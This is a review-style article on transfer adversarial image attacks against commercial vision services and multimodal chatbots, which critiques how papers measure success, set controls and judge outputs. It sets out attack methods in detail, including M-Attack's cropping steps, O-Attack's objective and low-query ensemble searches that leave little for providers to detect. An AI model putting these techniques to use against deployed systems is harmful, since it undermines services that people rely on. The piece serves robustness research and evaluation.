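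RFGSM may be an even clearer case. If its listed setting of 0.5 means that the random change uses half the budget, then the gradient step cancels that change for about half the values and doubles it for the rest. The L∞ distance is the same as for FGSM, but the RMSD falls from 25.5 to about 18. This drop alone could explain why the gain of 7.3 points disappears.

Across the experiments, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm and at most 0.41 with the L∞ distance. The two measures are correlated with each other at 0.51, so an appendix reports the correlation after removing the part of the L∞ distance that the L2 norm predicts. The remaining part is almost uncorrelated with misclassification, with values between −0.04 and −0.07.

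A larger L∞ budget may still help an attacker. Most of the attacks used all of the same budget, so the L∞ distance hardly varied among them and any effect would have been hard to detect. For FGSM, doubling ε also doubles the L2 norm. The finding does matter for comparisons between attacks, because two attacks with the same L∞ budget can disturb an image by different amounts. Part of dispersion reduction's lead over its competitors at Google could come from a larger RMSD within the same limit of 16.

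### Random perturbations

To test whether size causes the errors, which correlations can't establish, Mao and colleagues made perturbations with the largest possible L2 norm without using a gradient. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random and ran the surrogate on the result. They repeated this with new random patterns until the surrogate misclassified the picture or they reached 1,000 tries.

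| Service | Misclassification, average of nine attacks | Misclassification, random ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |

The random patterns did better than the average attack at every service, and four times as well at Alibaba. FGSM is a fairer comparison, because the average includes attacks that keep the perturbation small. FGSM also changes every value by 0.1, and the only difference is that it uses the gradient to choose the direction of each change. Based on the regression coefficients, FGSM on ResNets averaged an estimated 21.2% over the four services, compared with 29.4% for the random patterns.

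This baseline has the same L∞ distance and RMSD as the attack, so it is close to the control that earlier tests lacked. Compared with it, the ResNet gradients did not measurably add to the errors. That result fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that the gradient at the original photograph is the most transferable information, because FGSM should then have beaten a random choice of directions.

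The gradient looks more useful with other surrogates. In a separate experiment with pretrained VGG networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, FGSM averaged 30.9% based on the coefficients, about the same as the random patterns, and reached roughly 37% with VGG-16. A well-chosen surrogate may therefore help, but even then most of the errors could come simply from the size of the disturbance.

The random test did use some information from the surrogate, which selected the patterns, but this can have shaped them very little. For a 512 × 512 picture with three colour values per pixel, the cosine between a random pattern and the surrogate's gradient has a standard deviation of 1/√786,432, or about 0.001. The best of 1,000 patterns would typically reach about 0.004, so the selected patterns were still almost at right angles to the gradient. For FGSM, the cosine is about 0.8 if the gradient's values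 follow a normal distribution.

Selection could also have affected the rates by excluding some photographs. The paper doesn't say whether it counted photographs that never fooled the surrogate in 1,000 tries. If it left them out, the percentages describe only photographs that are easily misclassified when noise is added, and noise would have been less effective across all 200. A control with one random pattern per photograph and no selection would have settled this.

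The test also used a single, fairly large ε. With smaller perturbations, random noise may lose its effect sooner than a gradient-based attack. Mao and colleagues give no matching rate for the random patterns. That comparison would be more informative, because random noise isn't designed to produce the surrogate's wrong label.

### Pretraining, depth and training data

Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate for objects by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. For faces, it raised the error rate by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men. The object results puzzled Mao and colleagues, who reason that a surrogate more similar to the service should do better on both measures and a less similar one worse on both. They conclude that similarity between two models is not well defined.

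They tentatively suggest that an untargeted attack depends on where the boundary of the correct class lies, whereas a targeted one depends on the direction of the wrong class. This fits the maps that Liu and colleagues drew in 2016, which showed that leaving the correct class's area and reaching a particular label's area were clearly different problems. Two models can be similar in one respect and not the other, so the finding is stronger evidence against measuring similarity with a single score than against similarity itself. The higher matching rate may also arise because a more accurate surrogate probably makes more plausible mistakes, such as confusing two things that often appear together. A service that lists everything in the picture might return the second thing's label anyway.

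Earlier research on small models had found that simple surrogates transfer best. Mao and colleagues found no such pattern for objects, where ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers were within 0.2 points of each other. For faces, the shallowest was slightly better. Against a VGG-16 on their own computers, the ResNet with 34 layers did better than the other two, and the VGG surrogate with 16 layers beat the other three VGGs by almost 8 points. They conclude that a surrogate can be too simple or too deep. The VGG result is weak support for this, because the networks with 11, 13 and 19 layers performed practically identically. If 16 layers were the best depth, we would expect the networks with 13 and 19 layers to benefit a little as well. The 16-layer network could instead have transferred well by chance.

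The study compared ResNet, VGG-16 and Inception V3, and none was consistently the best. Augmentation and adversarial training had small effects that varied by task. For training a good surrogate, the study recommends "trial and error".

Zhang and colleagues reject this conclusion. They explain a surrogate's quality by its smoothness (how little its gradient changes when the picture changes slightly) and its gradient similarity (the cosine between its gradient and the target's). Adversarial training with small perturbations makes a surrogate smoother and improves transfer, but with large perturbations the surrogate's gradients become less similar to the target's and transfer gets worse. The regression by Mao and colleagues records only whether a surrogate was adversarially trained, so it could not have detected an effect that reverses as the perturbations grow. Augmentation looked neutral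 in the four-provider study, but Zhang and colleagues found that it generally made transfer worse, especially when it was strong.

The two studies tested under different conditions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues derived their explanation mainly from local models and by default trained surrogate and target on the same kind of data. An attacker can't do that with a commercial service, or measure how similar its gradients are to the surrogate's. But Zhang and colleagues report that surrogates built on their principles also transferred better to three commercial platforms, which suggests that an attacker can do better than guess when choosing a surrogate.

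### Confident surrogates and difficult photographs

Some attacks continue after the surrogate mislabels the image, until the wrong label's logit exceeds the runner-up's by a margin κ. Mao and colleagues found that a larger κ often didn't improve transfer. When they raised it from 60 to 200 for CW2, one surrogate's images fooled AWS no more often. A logit margin also depends on the scale of a network's logits, since doubling them all doubles the margin without changing the label. The gap between the two labels' probabilities predicted transfer better. Success rates at all four services rose almost linearly with this gap.

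They also found that photographs the surrogate misclassified before any alteration made better starting points than those it classified correctly. They recommend that attackers, and providers testing their own models, collect such photographs. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a picture that one model misclassifies is more likely to be misclassified by another. The services may therefore have made more errors on these photographs even before alteration, and the comparison doesn't include the unaltered versions.

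### A low estimate for a skilled attacker

The averages are what an attacker could expect from picking a method blindly, and several design choices keep them low. The surrogates learned the task from only about 4,000 training photographs in ten classes, though the pretrained ones could also draw on features from the rest of ImageNet. None of the nine attacks combined several surrogates, and none used momentum or random transformations, which attackers had added to PGD-style methods years before. Mao and colleagues also say that they did not look for the best settings for their attacks. *StyLess* (2023) reports that a later attack changed Google's top label for 85.2% of 1,000 photographs, though changing the top label is a much easier criterion to meet than the 2022 study's.

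The lack of ensembles also affects how *Transfer Attacks Revisited* presents its results on targeted attacks. Mao and colleagues contrast their positive matching rates with the finding of Liu and colleagues that targeted attacks "almost never transfer". But that finding applied to methods that predate Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack, which did transfer many target labels to other models. The paper mentions the ensemble attack in its related-work section but omits it from the table comparing old and new conclusions.

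The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Both found that targeted transfer was uncommon with single surrogates. The four services matched the surrogate's label for 2.9% to 10.0% of images, under a rule that accepted any wrong class the surrogate produced. The 2016 ensemble reached 18% at Clarifai for labels chosen in advance, though that figure depends on its authors' judgement of which results came close.

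## Google Cloud Vision and Baidu as a final test in papers on new attacks

Mao and colleagues set out to study commercial services. Many other papers that report success rates for Google Cloud Vision instead propose a new way of computing perturbations, compare it with older ones on public ImageNet models, and end with a short test on the service.

Papers add this test partly because local tests had become too easy. In untargeted attacks on six public networks, the method that *StyLess* builds on already fooled the networks with 96.2% to 99.8% of its images, and the new version raised these rates by at most 3 points. On Google Cloud Vision, the two methods differed by almost 10 points.

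Researchers also reuse each other's test designs. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses the L∞ budget and success rule from TREMBA, an earlier query-based attack, so that the results can be compared. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) follows *On Success and Simplicity* in treating an ImageNet class and a Google label as the same if they have similar meanings.

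### What the new methods change

The methods from 2022 and 2023 are designed to keep the perturbation from overfitting to one surrogate model, and they modify the optimisation at different points.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, change what the search looks for. Their attack solves

min over x′ of max over n of J(x′ + n, t), with L∞(x, x′) ≤ 16 and every value of n between −16 and 16.

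J is the surrogate's loss for the target label t. At each step, the attack first finds the extra change n that does most to undo the perturbation. It then adjusts x′ so that the surrogate tends to return the target label even with n added. An image that still gets the target label with n added should also get it from models that differ moderately from the surrogate. The search for n begins only after the first 100 of 400 steps, because it helps little while the attack is still weak.

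*StyLess* varies the surrogate instead. It inserts a layer that randomly shifts and rescales the network's activations, which imitates changes in colour, texture and lighting. At each step, the attack adds up the gradients of the original network and ten variants that still classify the unaltered photograph correctly.

Zhu and colleagues retrain the surrogate before the attack, and call the result a distribution-relevant attack (DRA). A classifier's gradient shows how to raise the probability of a label, which needn't make the picture look any more like that class. They fine-tune the network so that

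∇ₓ log p(y | x) ≈ ∇ₓ log p_D(x | y).

The right-hand side is the direction that makes the picture more typical of real photographs of class y. An ordinary iterative attack on the fine-tuned network then pushes the picture towards the target class, or away from its original class. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about 160 hours on one graphics processor and lowers the network's accuracy.

*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents M3D, a method that trains a generator alongside two surrogate models. The generator is a network that turns any photograph into an adversarial image for one target class. M3D trains the surrogates to classify ordinary photographs correctly while differing as much as possible in their outputs on the generator's images, and it trains the generator to make both surrogates return the target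 label.

Cai and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of losses, Σᵢ wᵢ · Jᵢ(x′), over an ensemble of 20 surrogates. The weights start equal. If the first image fails, the attack tries a higher and a lower weight for one surrogate, computes an image with each, sends both images to the service and keeps the weights that did better. Only the first image is a pure transfer attack, because all later images depend on the service's responses.

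### Results at Google in 2022 and 2023

| Paper | Surrogate | Images | Budget ε | Success means | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500 | 16 | target or similar label among the ten returned | 232 (46.4%) | 342 (68.4%) |
| Zhu and colleagues, targeted | ResNet-50, fine-tuned for DRA | 500 | 16 | target or similar label in the list | 19.4% | 48.6% |
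| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted | ResNet-50, fine-tuned for DRA | 500 | 16 | correct class no longer in the list | 51.8% | 86.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100 per target class | 16 | target or listed synonym among the ten returned | 0% to 26% | 23% to 61% |
| *StyLess* | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 16 | top label changed | 75.6% | 85.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | 20 networks | 100 | 12 | top label changed | about 8 queries per image | 91%, 2.9 queries per image |

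Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and *StyLess* do not restate the budget for the Google test, so the budget given for each is the paper's general setting. Zhao and colleagues describe success as the target appearing anywhere in the list, although they label the figures top-1 rates in their table's caption.

These are historical results, and the main text of none of the five papers gives the date of the test.

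Such figures are best used to compare two methods within one paper. The 95% intervals for 232 and 342 successes out of 500 are 42% to 51% and 64% to 72%, so chance can't explain the difference that Qin and colleagues report. They also chose a demanding baseline, which combined momentum, shifted and resized images, and blends with other photographs. Adding their own method to it produced 110 more successes.

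Zhao and colleagues compare M3D with TTP, an earlier method that trains a generator against a fixed surrogate. Successes per 100 images rose from 0 with TTP to 24 with M3D for grey owl, 4 to 37 for goose, 4 to 23 for parachute, 25 to 61 for bulldog and 26 to 47 for street sign. They drew 100 adversarial images at random for each method and don't say whether both sets came from the same photographs. The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain differences this large and consistent, but the exact gains are less certain than in a matched test.

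The untargeted comparison by Zhu and colleagues is weaker than it looks because, at Google, they tested their method, DRA, only against PGD and the method from *On Success and Simplicity*, which was designed for targeted attacks. These reached 50.6% and 51.8%. Their local tests also included stronger untargeted methods, one of which fooled VGG-19 with 83.6% of its images, compared with 53.0% for PGD and 98.3% for DRA. Against that method, DRA would probably still have led at Google, but by much less than 35 points.

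Perturbations within the same budget may also differ in size. PGD, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, starts from a random perturbation between −16 and 16 and takes ten steps of 2. If the gradient never changed sign at any pixel value, the RMSD would be about 14. If the signs were random at every step, it would be between 9 and 10. Fine-tuning for DRA penalises large gradients, which may make their signs change less often between steps. DRA's images could therefore be more distorted than PGD's, which may explain part of DRA's lead in the untargeted test.

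### Queries in the ensemble search

The 91% success rate that Cai and colleagues report includes the benefit of repeated attempts. If the first image leaves the top label unchanged, the attack sends another, and it stops once one succeeds. In their local experiments, repeated attempts raised the success rate of targeted attacks on VGG-19 from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50. They don't give the first-query rate at Google, which would be the figure to compare with the other papers.

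The average of 2.9 queries also seems to leave out the failures. Cai and colleagues allowed up to 50 queries per image in their experiments, so nine failures would take 450 queries, but 100 images at an average of 2.9 make only 290. Unless they used a lower limit for Google, the average covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. Even so, an attack with so few queries would leave very little to detect for a provider looking for suspicious bursts of similar uploads.

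### Unaltered photographs and random noise

Two of the five papers, those by Zhu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, use only photographs that Google labelled correctly before the attack. *StyLess* takes Google's original top label as the reference whether or not it was correct, so a change from a wrong label to a right one would count as a success.

A targeted test needs a different check, which is how often the target label appears without an attack. None of the three papers with targeted results reports this for Google. This matters most for M3D's bulldog class, for which Zhao and colleagues also accepted the label "dog". More than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds. If the photographs came from all the other classes, about 12 in 100 already showed a dog, and Google could correctly have returned "dog" for them. Those photographs would account for almost half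 of TTP's 25 successes and a fifth of M3D's 61. For grey owl, goose and parachute, where accidental matches should be much rarer, M3D averaged 28%.

The results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that lenient matching adds a few points to the success rate at Google. Targeted PGD images computed on ResNet-50 reached their target in 0.6% to 2.8% of cases on other public networks, but in 8.2% at Google. A commercial model with its own label list is probably not easier to steer towards an ImageNet class than other ImageNet models are. A list of several labels, with similar ones accepted, gives a weak attack more chances to succeed. DRA, by contrast, did worse at Google (48.6%) than on the public networks (75.9% to 94.2%), so lenient matching can't explain most of its successes.

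None of the five papers describes a random-noise control in its account of the Google test. Noise might therefore have produced some of the first 75.6% for *StyLess*, and only the last 9.6 points are clearly due to the new method.

### Why the rates don't measure how often the service fails

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, PGD removed the correct class from Google's list for 50.6% of images within a budget of 16, whereas the regression by Mao and colleagues predicts only about 24% for PGD with a larger budget of 25.5. Both attacks took ten steps on a ResNet, and both studies required the correct class to disappear from the answer. The studies differed in their photographs, in how the surrogates were trained and in which labels they treated as equivalent, and these differences evidently matter as much as many improvements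 in method.

Qin and colleagues also tested the version of their attack that had performed best in their local experiments. This is sensible when the aim is to show what an attack can do, but it makes the result an estimate for a strong attack on ImageNet photographs. A customer's uploads may be screenshots, product pictures or badly lit phone photographs, and few will have been altered.

A change in the provider's model could greatly raise or lower the success rate. The images that Qin and colleagues computed on ResNet-50 reached their target in 64% to 94% of attempts against five public convolutional networks. Against a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the rate was 7.4%. A provider that switched from a convolutional network to a vision transformer could therefore block most of these images without intending to. The 68.4% measured at Google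 in 2022 is weak evidence of how the service would perform today.

### Tests since 2025

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) is based on the idea that targeted images may fail to transfer because different models use different parts of a picture to recognise the same object. A pattern that one surrogate classifies as a marmoset may lie in an area that has little effect on another model's output. The attack divides the photograph into 16 blocks and picks nine at random at each step. For each of the nine, it makes a copy of the photograph that keeps only that block and fills the rest with a uniform colour. It then pushes the nine copies and the whole photograph towards the same target label, so that each part of the final image should be able to produce the label by itself.

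The paper tests this explanation by measuring how much of another model's area of attention the surrogate's area covers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average share rose from 38% to 65% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% for Inception V3. Attacks on transformers also improved. When the new method was combined with the strongest earlier method in the comparison, images computed on ResNet-50 reached their target on Swin, a transformer, in 54.2% of cases, up from 41.5%. The paper again uses Google Cloud Vision as a final test and reports that the results there also favour the new method.

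*Everywhere Attack*, DRA and M3D all add features of the target class to the picture. In an enlarged perturbation by Zhu and colleagues, a tree frog takes on the texture of corn. Zhao and colleagues fed M3D's perturbations to classifiers without the photographs, and two networks that hadn't been used as surrogates assigned the target label to 46% and 54% of them. When a service returns "corn" for such an image, it may be detecting a faint but real pattern of corn. This helps explain why these attacks transfer to a model with different labels. It is also a reason to check that people still see only the original object, since an L∞ budget can't guarantee that.

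A test on Baidu's service in November 2025 used 60 images and counted success both by the top label and by the top five. Using both criteria is an improvement because it separates images that merely reorder the labels from those that change the list more thoroughly. But the sample is small, and at a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval runs from 38% to 62%. A 10-point lead, about what *StyLess* had at Google, would be six images. If the new method got that lead by winning on ten images and losing on four, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

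## Commercial multimodal models that answer in free text

Multimodal language models such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini take a picture and a written question and answer in ordinary sentences. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors called embeddings, and a language model uses these to write its answer. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many systems use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. CLIP is a public pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can't see which encoder a closed commercial model uses.

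These models have no label list, so nobody has to translate ImageNet categories into a service's vocabulary, but someone has to read each answer and decide whether the description is wrong (for an untargeted attack) or fits the attacker's target (for a targeted one). Both are matters of degree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, looked at failed attacks by three earlier methods and found that 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Calling a photograph of a dog an abstract image, for example, is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

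### Bard and other chatbots in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested Google's chatbot soon after it began to accept pictures. They counted wrong descriptions of any kind, so the attack was untargeted. Their project page, *Attack Bard* (2023), reports three results:

- With unaltered pictures, Bard gave no wrong descriptions and rejected 1% of the pictures.
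- With perturbations computed on the embeddings of public vision encoders, it described 22% wrongly and rejected 5%.
- With perturbations computed on the text output of a public multimodal model, it described 10% wrongly and rejected 1%.

The results for the unaltered pictures show that the alterations caused the wrong descriptions, but the page lists no result for random noise, so some of the 22% could have occurred with random alterations too.

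The embedding attack's success rate on other chatbots was 26% for Bing Chat, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, so the rate for one of these products was a poor guide to the others.

### Matching embeddings instead of raising a class probability

The 2016 ensemble attack raised the probability of one ImageNet category, which had to be on the surrogates' label list. Attacks on multimodal models usually start from a target picture xₜ instead, and look for the altered image x′ that maximises

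cos( f(x′), f(xₜ) ) = f(x′) · f(xₜ) / ( ‖f(x′)‖ · ‖f(xₜ)‖ ), with L∞(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f is the surrogate's image encoder. If the attacker has a target sentence c instead of a picture, its text-encoder embedding g(c) replaces f(xₜ).

Embedding matching is similar to attacking an ordinary classifier. In a classifier, the logit for category t is wₜ · F(x′) plus a constant, where F(x′) is the output of the last feature layer and wₜ is a fixed weight vector for that category. Raising the logit pulls the features towards one of a thousand fixed directions. Embedding matching replaces wₜ with the embedding of any picture or sentence, so the attacker can aim for "a man asleep among cats" even though no classifier has such a category.

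*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes both versions and gives a reason to prefer a target picture. Research at the time suggested that such models may ignore word order, which would make a sentence's embedding an unreliable guide to the scene it describes.

Li and colleagues' 2025 attack, M-Attack, adds random cropping. Each of its 300 steps works as follows:

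1. Cut out a random part of the altered picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the part to full size.
2. Compute its embedding, and that of the target picture or a crop of it, on three CLIP encoders.
3. Average the three cosines and change the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises the average.
4. Clip every value to within 16 of the original.

Because the crops keep changing, many parts of the picture have to resemble the target. Without cropping, the embedding of the whole picture came closest to the target's on the surrogate models, but the attack transferred worst to commercial models.

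### Strict and lenient judgements of M-Attack

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 photographs from the 2017 adversarial attack competition dataset, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and judged the results in two ways. First, they wrote several keywords for each target picture by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o check which of them fitted the attacked model's description. They reviewed 20% of GPT-4o's outputs themselves. Second, they had the attacked model describe both the adversarial image and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success.

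| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle comes from the first column. For GPT-4o, that column counts 95 successes, but only 82 images matched even one keyword, so at least 13 of the successes matched none. The strictest rule gives 13%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 21%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A description such as "a child at a table" would miss the keywords "eating" and "cake" but still show that the attack had changed the main subject, and a hand-written keyword list may include details that an ordinary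 description of the target would leave out.

A lenient rule could also count accidental matches, and the weaker attacks in the comparison give a rough idea of how often this happens. With AttackVLM, an earlier embedding-matching method, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword in 8% of cases, whether the budget was 4, 8 or 16. A real effect should grow with the budget, so most of these matches are probably accidental. By the similarity score, AttackVLM succeeded in only 1% to 2% of cases. The 0.3 threshold therefore accepts descriptions that contain only part of the target, but rarely accepts unrelated ones.

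M-Attack's success depended heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. Its similarity-based success rate against GPT-4o rose from 26% at ε = 4 to 82% at ε = 8 and 95% at ε = 16. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at the same budgets were 1%, 5% and 29%.

### Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9

Two large tests from autumn 2026 used a threshold of 0.5, which Jia and colleagues take to mean that the adversarial image shares the target's subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at 0.9. Of the images made with its new method, FRA-Attack, 3.8% passed that higher threshold on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

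Two papers tested M-Attack on GPT-5.4, which allows a rough comparison. It succeeded with 0.3% of its images at a similarity threshold of 0.9 in one test, and with 21.9% at a threshold of 0.5 in the test by Jia and colleagues. The average similarity was almost the same, 0.268 and 0.255, so the threshold probably explains most of the difference. Success rates for multimodal models are therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

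The judge can also vary between papers that use the same threshold. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured 29.1% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, also with 1,000 images and a threshold of 0.5. Jia and colleagues measured seven points less, even though they gave the attack two additional surrogates. Differences in target pictures, judging prompts or model settings could account for the gap, and a new method's lead over results copied from another paper could easily be that size.

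### New objectives in 2026

Nie and colleagues' method, O-Attack, uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack but matches more than the final embedding. The researchers measured how similarly different layers arrange the same 1,000 pictures and captions. They found that pictures and text already correspond in several late layers, and that the greatest similarity between a surrogate and an open multimodal model was not always in the last layer. O-Attack therefore uses up to 15 late layers of the picture encoder. Simplified to one layer and one surrogate, it maximises

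cos( f(x′), f(xₜ) ) + α · [ cos( f(x′), g(cₜ) ) − cos( f(x′), g(cₛ) ) ],

where cₜ is a caption of the target picture, cₛ a caption of the original, and α the weight of the text part. The last term pushes the image away from its own description. The full objective also penalises variation in the scores across surrogates and crops, so a very high score on one surrogate can't make up for a poor one on another. Averaging probabilities in 2016 had allowed exactly that.

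The text part of O-Attack seems to help. Without it, the average success rate over six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. O-Attack also uses target pictures, so this result is consistent with the earlier preference for them.

Jia and colleagues add local matching in their method, IAU-FOA. A modern vision encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. The attack groups the vectors of the altered image and the target into ten clusters each, then pairs similar clusters and tries to make them more alike. It gives less weight to clusters without a good match, to avoid fitting the perturbation to accidental similarities. At each step, it also averages the gradients from five versions of the image, with random colour shifts and brightness from a quarter to four times the original. The surrogates are the three CLIP encoders and two other public models, DINOv2 and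 InternVL3-1B.

In a test on 100 image pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% over six commercial models. The rate fell to 69.2% without local matching and to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes.

Combining surrogates still helps, though less than it did against Clarifai. O-Attack's average success rate was 60.0% with one CLIP encoder, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Its perturbations have an RMSD of about 11, calculated from the norms that Nie and colleagues report, which is roughly a third of the 2016 ensemble's. MPCAttack, one of the strongest earlier methods, has an RMSD of about 12, so greater distortion can't explain O-Attack's higher success rate.

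### Commercial models tested in 2026

O-Attack and IAU-FOA both start from 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition dataset and draw 1,000 target pictures at random from COCO. The budget is 16. O-Attack succeeded with 77.2% of its images on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, 85.7% on Grok 4.3 and 73.1% on Amazon's Nova 2. (The paper's references for Claude and Gemini are to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.) The lowest of O-Attack's 24 rates was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0.

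In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-4o judged the descriptions. The table also gives their results for earlier models from the same providers, tested on the same 1,000 pairs of original and target pictures.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
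| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks had less success on OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models than on their older ones, but slightly more on Google's newer models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that success rates rose between earlier Anthropic versions, from 69.2% for Claude 4.6 to 76.5% for Claude 4.7. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to mislead. The order of the providers has also changed. In 2025, M-Attack did far better on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in 2026 it succeeded with 53.5% of its images on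 Claude Opus 4.8 and only 28.5% on GPT-5.5.

Accidental matches contribute very little to these rates. COA, another transfer attack, used the same image pairs, surrogates and perturbation budget as IAU-FOA, but averaged 0.1% on the six older commercial models. A perturbation within this budget therefore doesn't produce the target unless it has the right structure, so a random-noise control would hardly change the conclusion for these targeted attacks.

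None of these papers reports a test on a model released after August 2026. Most send images through programming interfaces or don't specify how they sent them, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows answers from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, all three described an altered image of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't establish a success rate. The paper calls its method "response-guided", so it may not be a pure transfer attack.

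The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every photograph, which takes O-Attack about four minutes on one graphics card. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead looks for a single perturbation that steers many pictures towards the same target, and describes itself as the first study to do this against closed commercial models.

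### Small samples, filters and reasoning

IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 image pairs, but 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings on 100 pairs, which could have inflated the 85.5% figure. However, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points higher on the 100 pairs, although nobody had tuned them on those pairs. The simplest explanation is that the 100 pairs were easier.

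Jia and colleagues tested defences on 100 pairs by passing the adversarial images through six filters before the models received them. IAU-FOA's average fell from 85.5% without a filter to 80.3% with JPEG compression, 60.5% with a median filter, and 58.7% with DISCO, a trained network that tries to remove perturbations. Comparing 60.5% with the main result of 75.0% would make the median filter look less effective than it was.

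Nie and colleagues' comparison of budgets may have a similar problem. O-Attack's average success rate was 47.7% at ε = 8, 67.3% at 12 and 81.4% at 16. The rates for individual models are whole percentages at the two smaller budgets, which suggests 100 images, but the figures at 16 come from the main test, which used 1,000. The success rate surely rises with the budget, but the size of each increase is uncertain.

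Reasoning at length before answering seems to do little to help a model notice that something is wrong with the picture. When the models used extended reasoning, FRA-Attack's success rate at the 0.9 threshold fell from 3.8% to 3.3% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 12.1% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. Nie and colleagues present this as evidence that reasoning can make the error worse, but if this test also used 100 images, the six additional successes could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it works on text, after the same vision components have already processed the picture.

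### Questions with known answers

A description can resemble the target and still mention the original object. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a camera to resemble a busy street, most models described traffic and signs, but Seed 2.0 described a composite scene. A similarity score measures only how much of the target appears in the description, not whether the original content is gone. Jia and colleagues' prompt also limits descriptions to 25 words, which leaves little room to mention both the target and the original.

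Nie and colleagues also tested, without a similarity judge, whether models could still answer questions about the original picture after the attack. They asked six commercial models about 300 photographs from VQA v2, a public collection of pictures with questions and recorded answers. Average accuracy, with partial credit for some answers, fell from 60.7% before the attack to 16.1% after it. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%, and Claude 4.6's from 45.2% to 7.4%.

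As in the cat tests, the drop in accuracy matters more than the final accuracy, because Claude 4.6 already answered more than half of the questions wrongly before the attack. Unlike the targeted test, this one counts any disturbance that leads to a wrong answer, and Nie and colleagues do not report accuracy under random noise of the same size. M-Attack, which is much weaker at producing the target, still lowered average accuracy to 29.3%. Part of the loss may therefore come from damage to the picture and the rest from the target's content.

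## How success was judged without shared labels

Nie and colleagues could check multimodal models' replies about VQA v2 photographs against recorded answers. There is no such answer key for the labels of a cloud vision service, so everyone who tested one had to write a rule for judging success. These rules differ so much that the same reply can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

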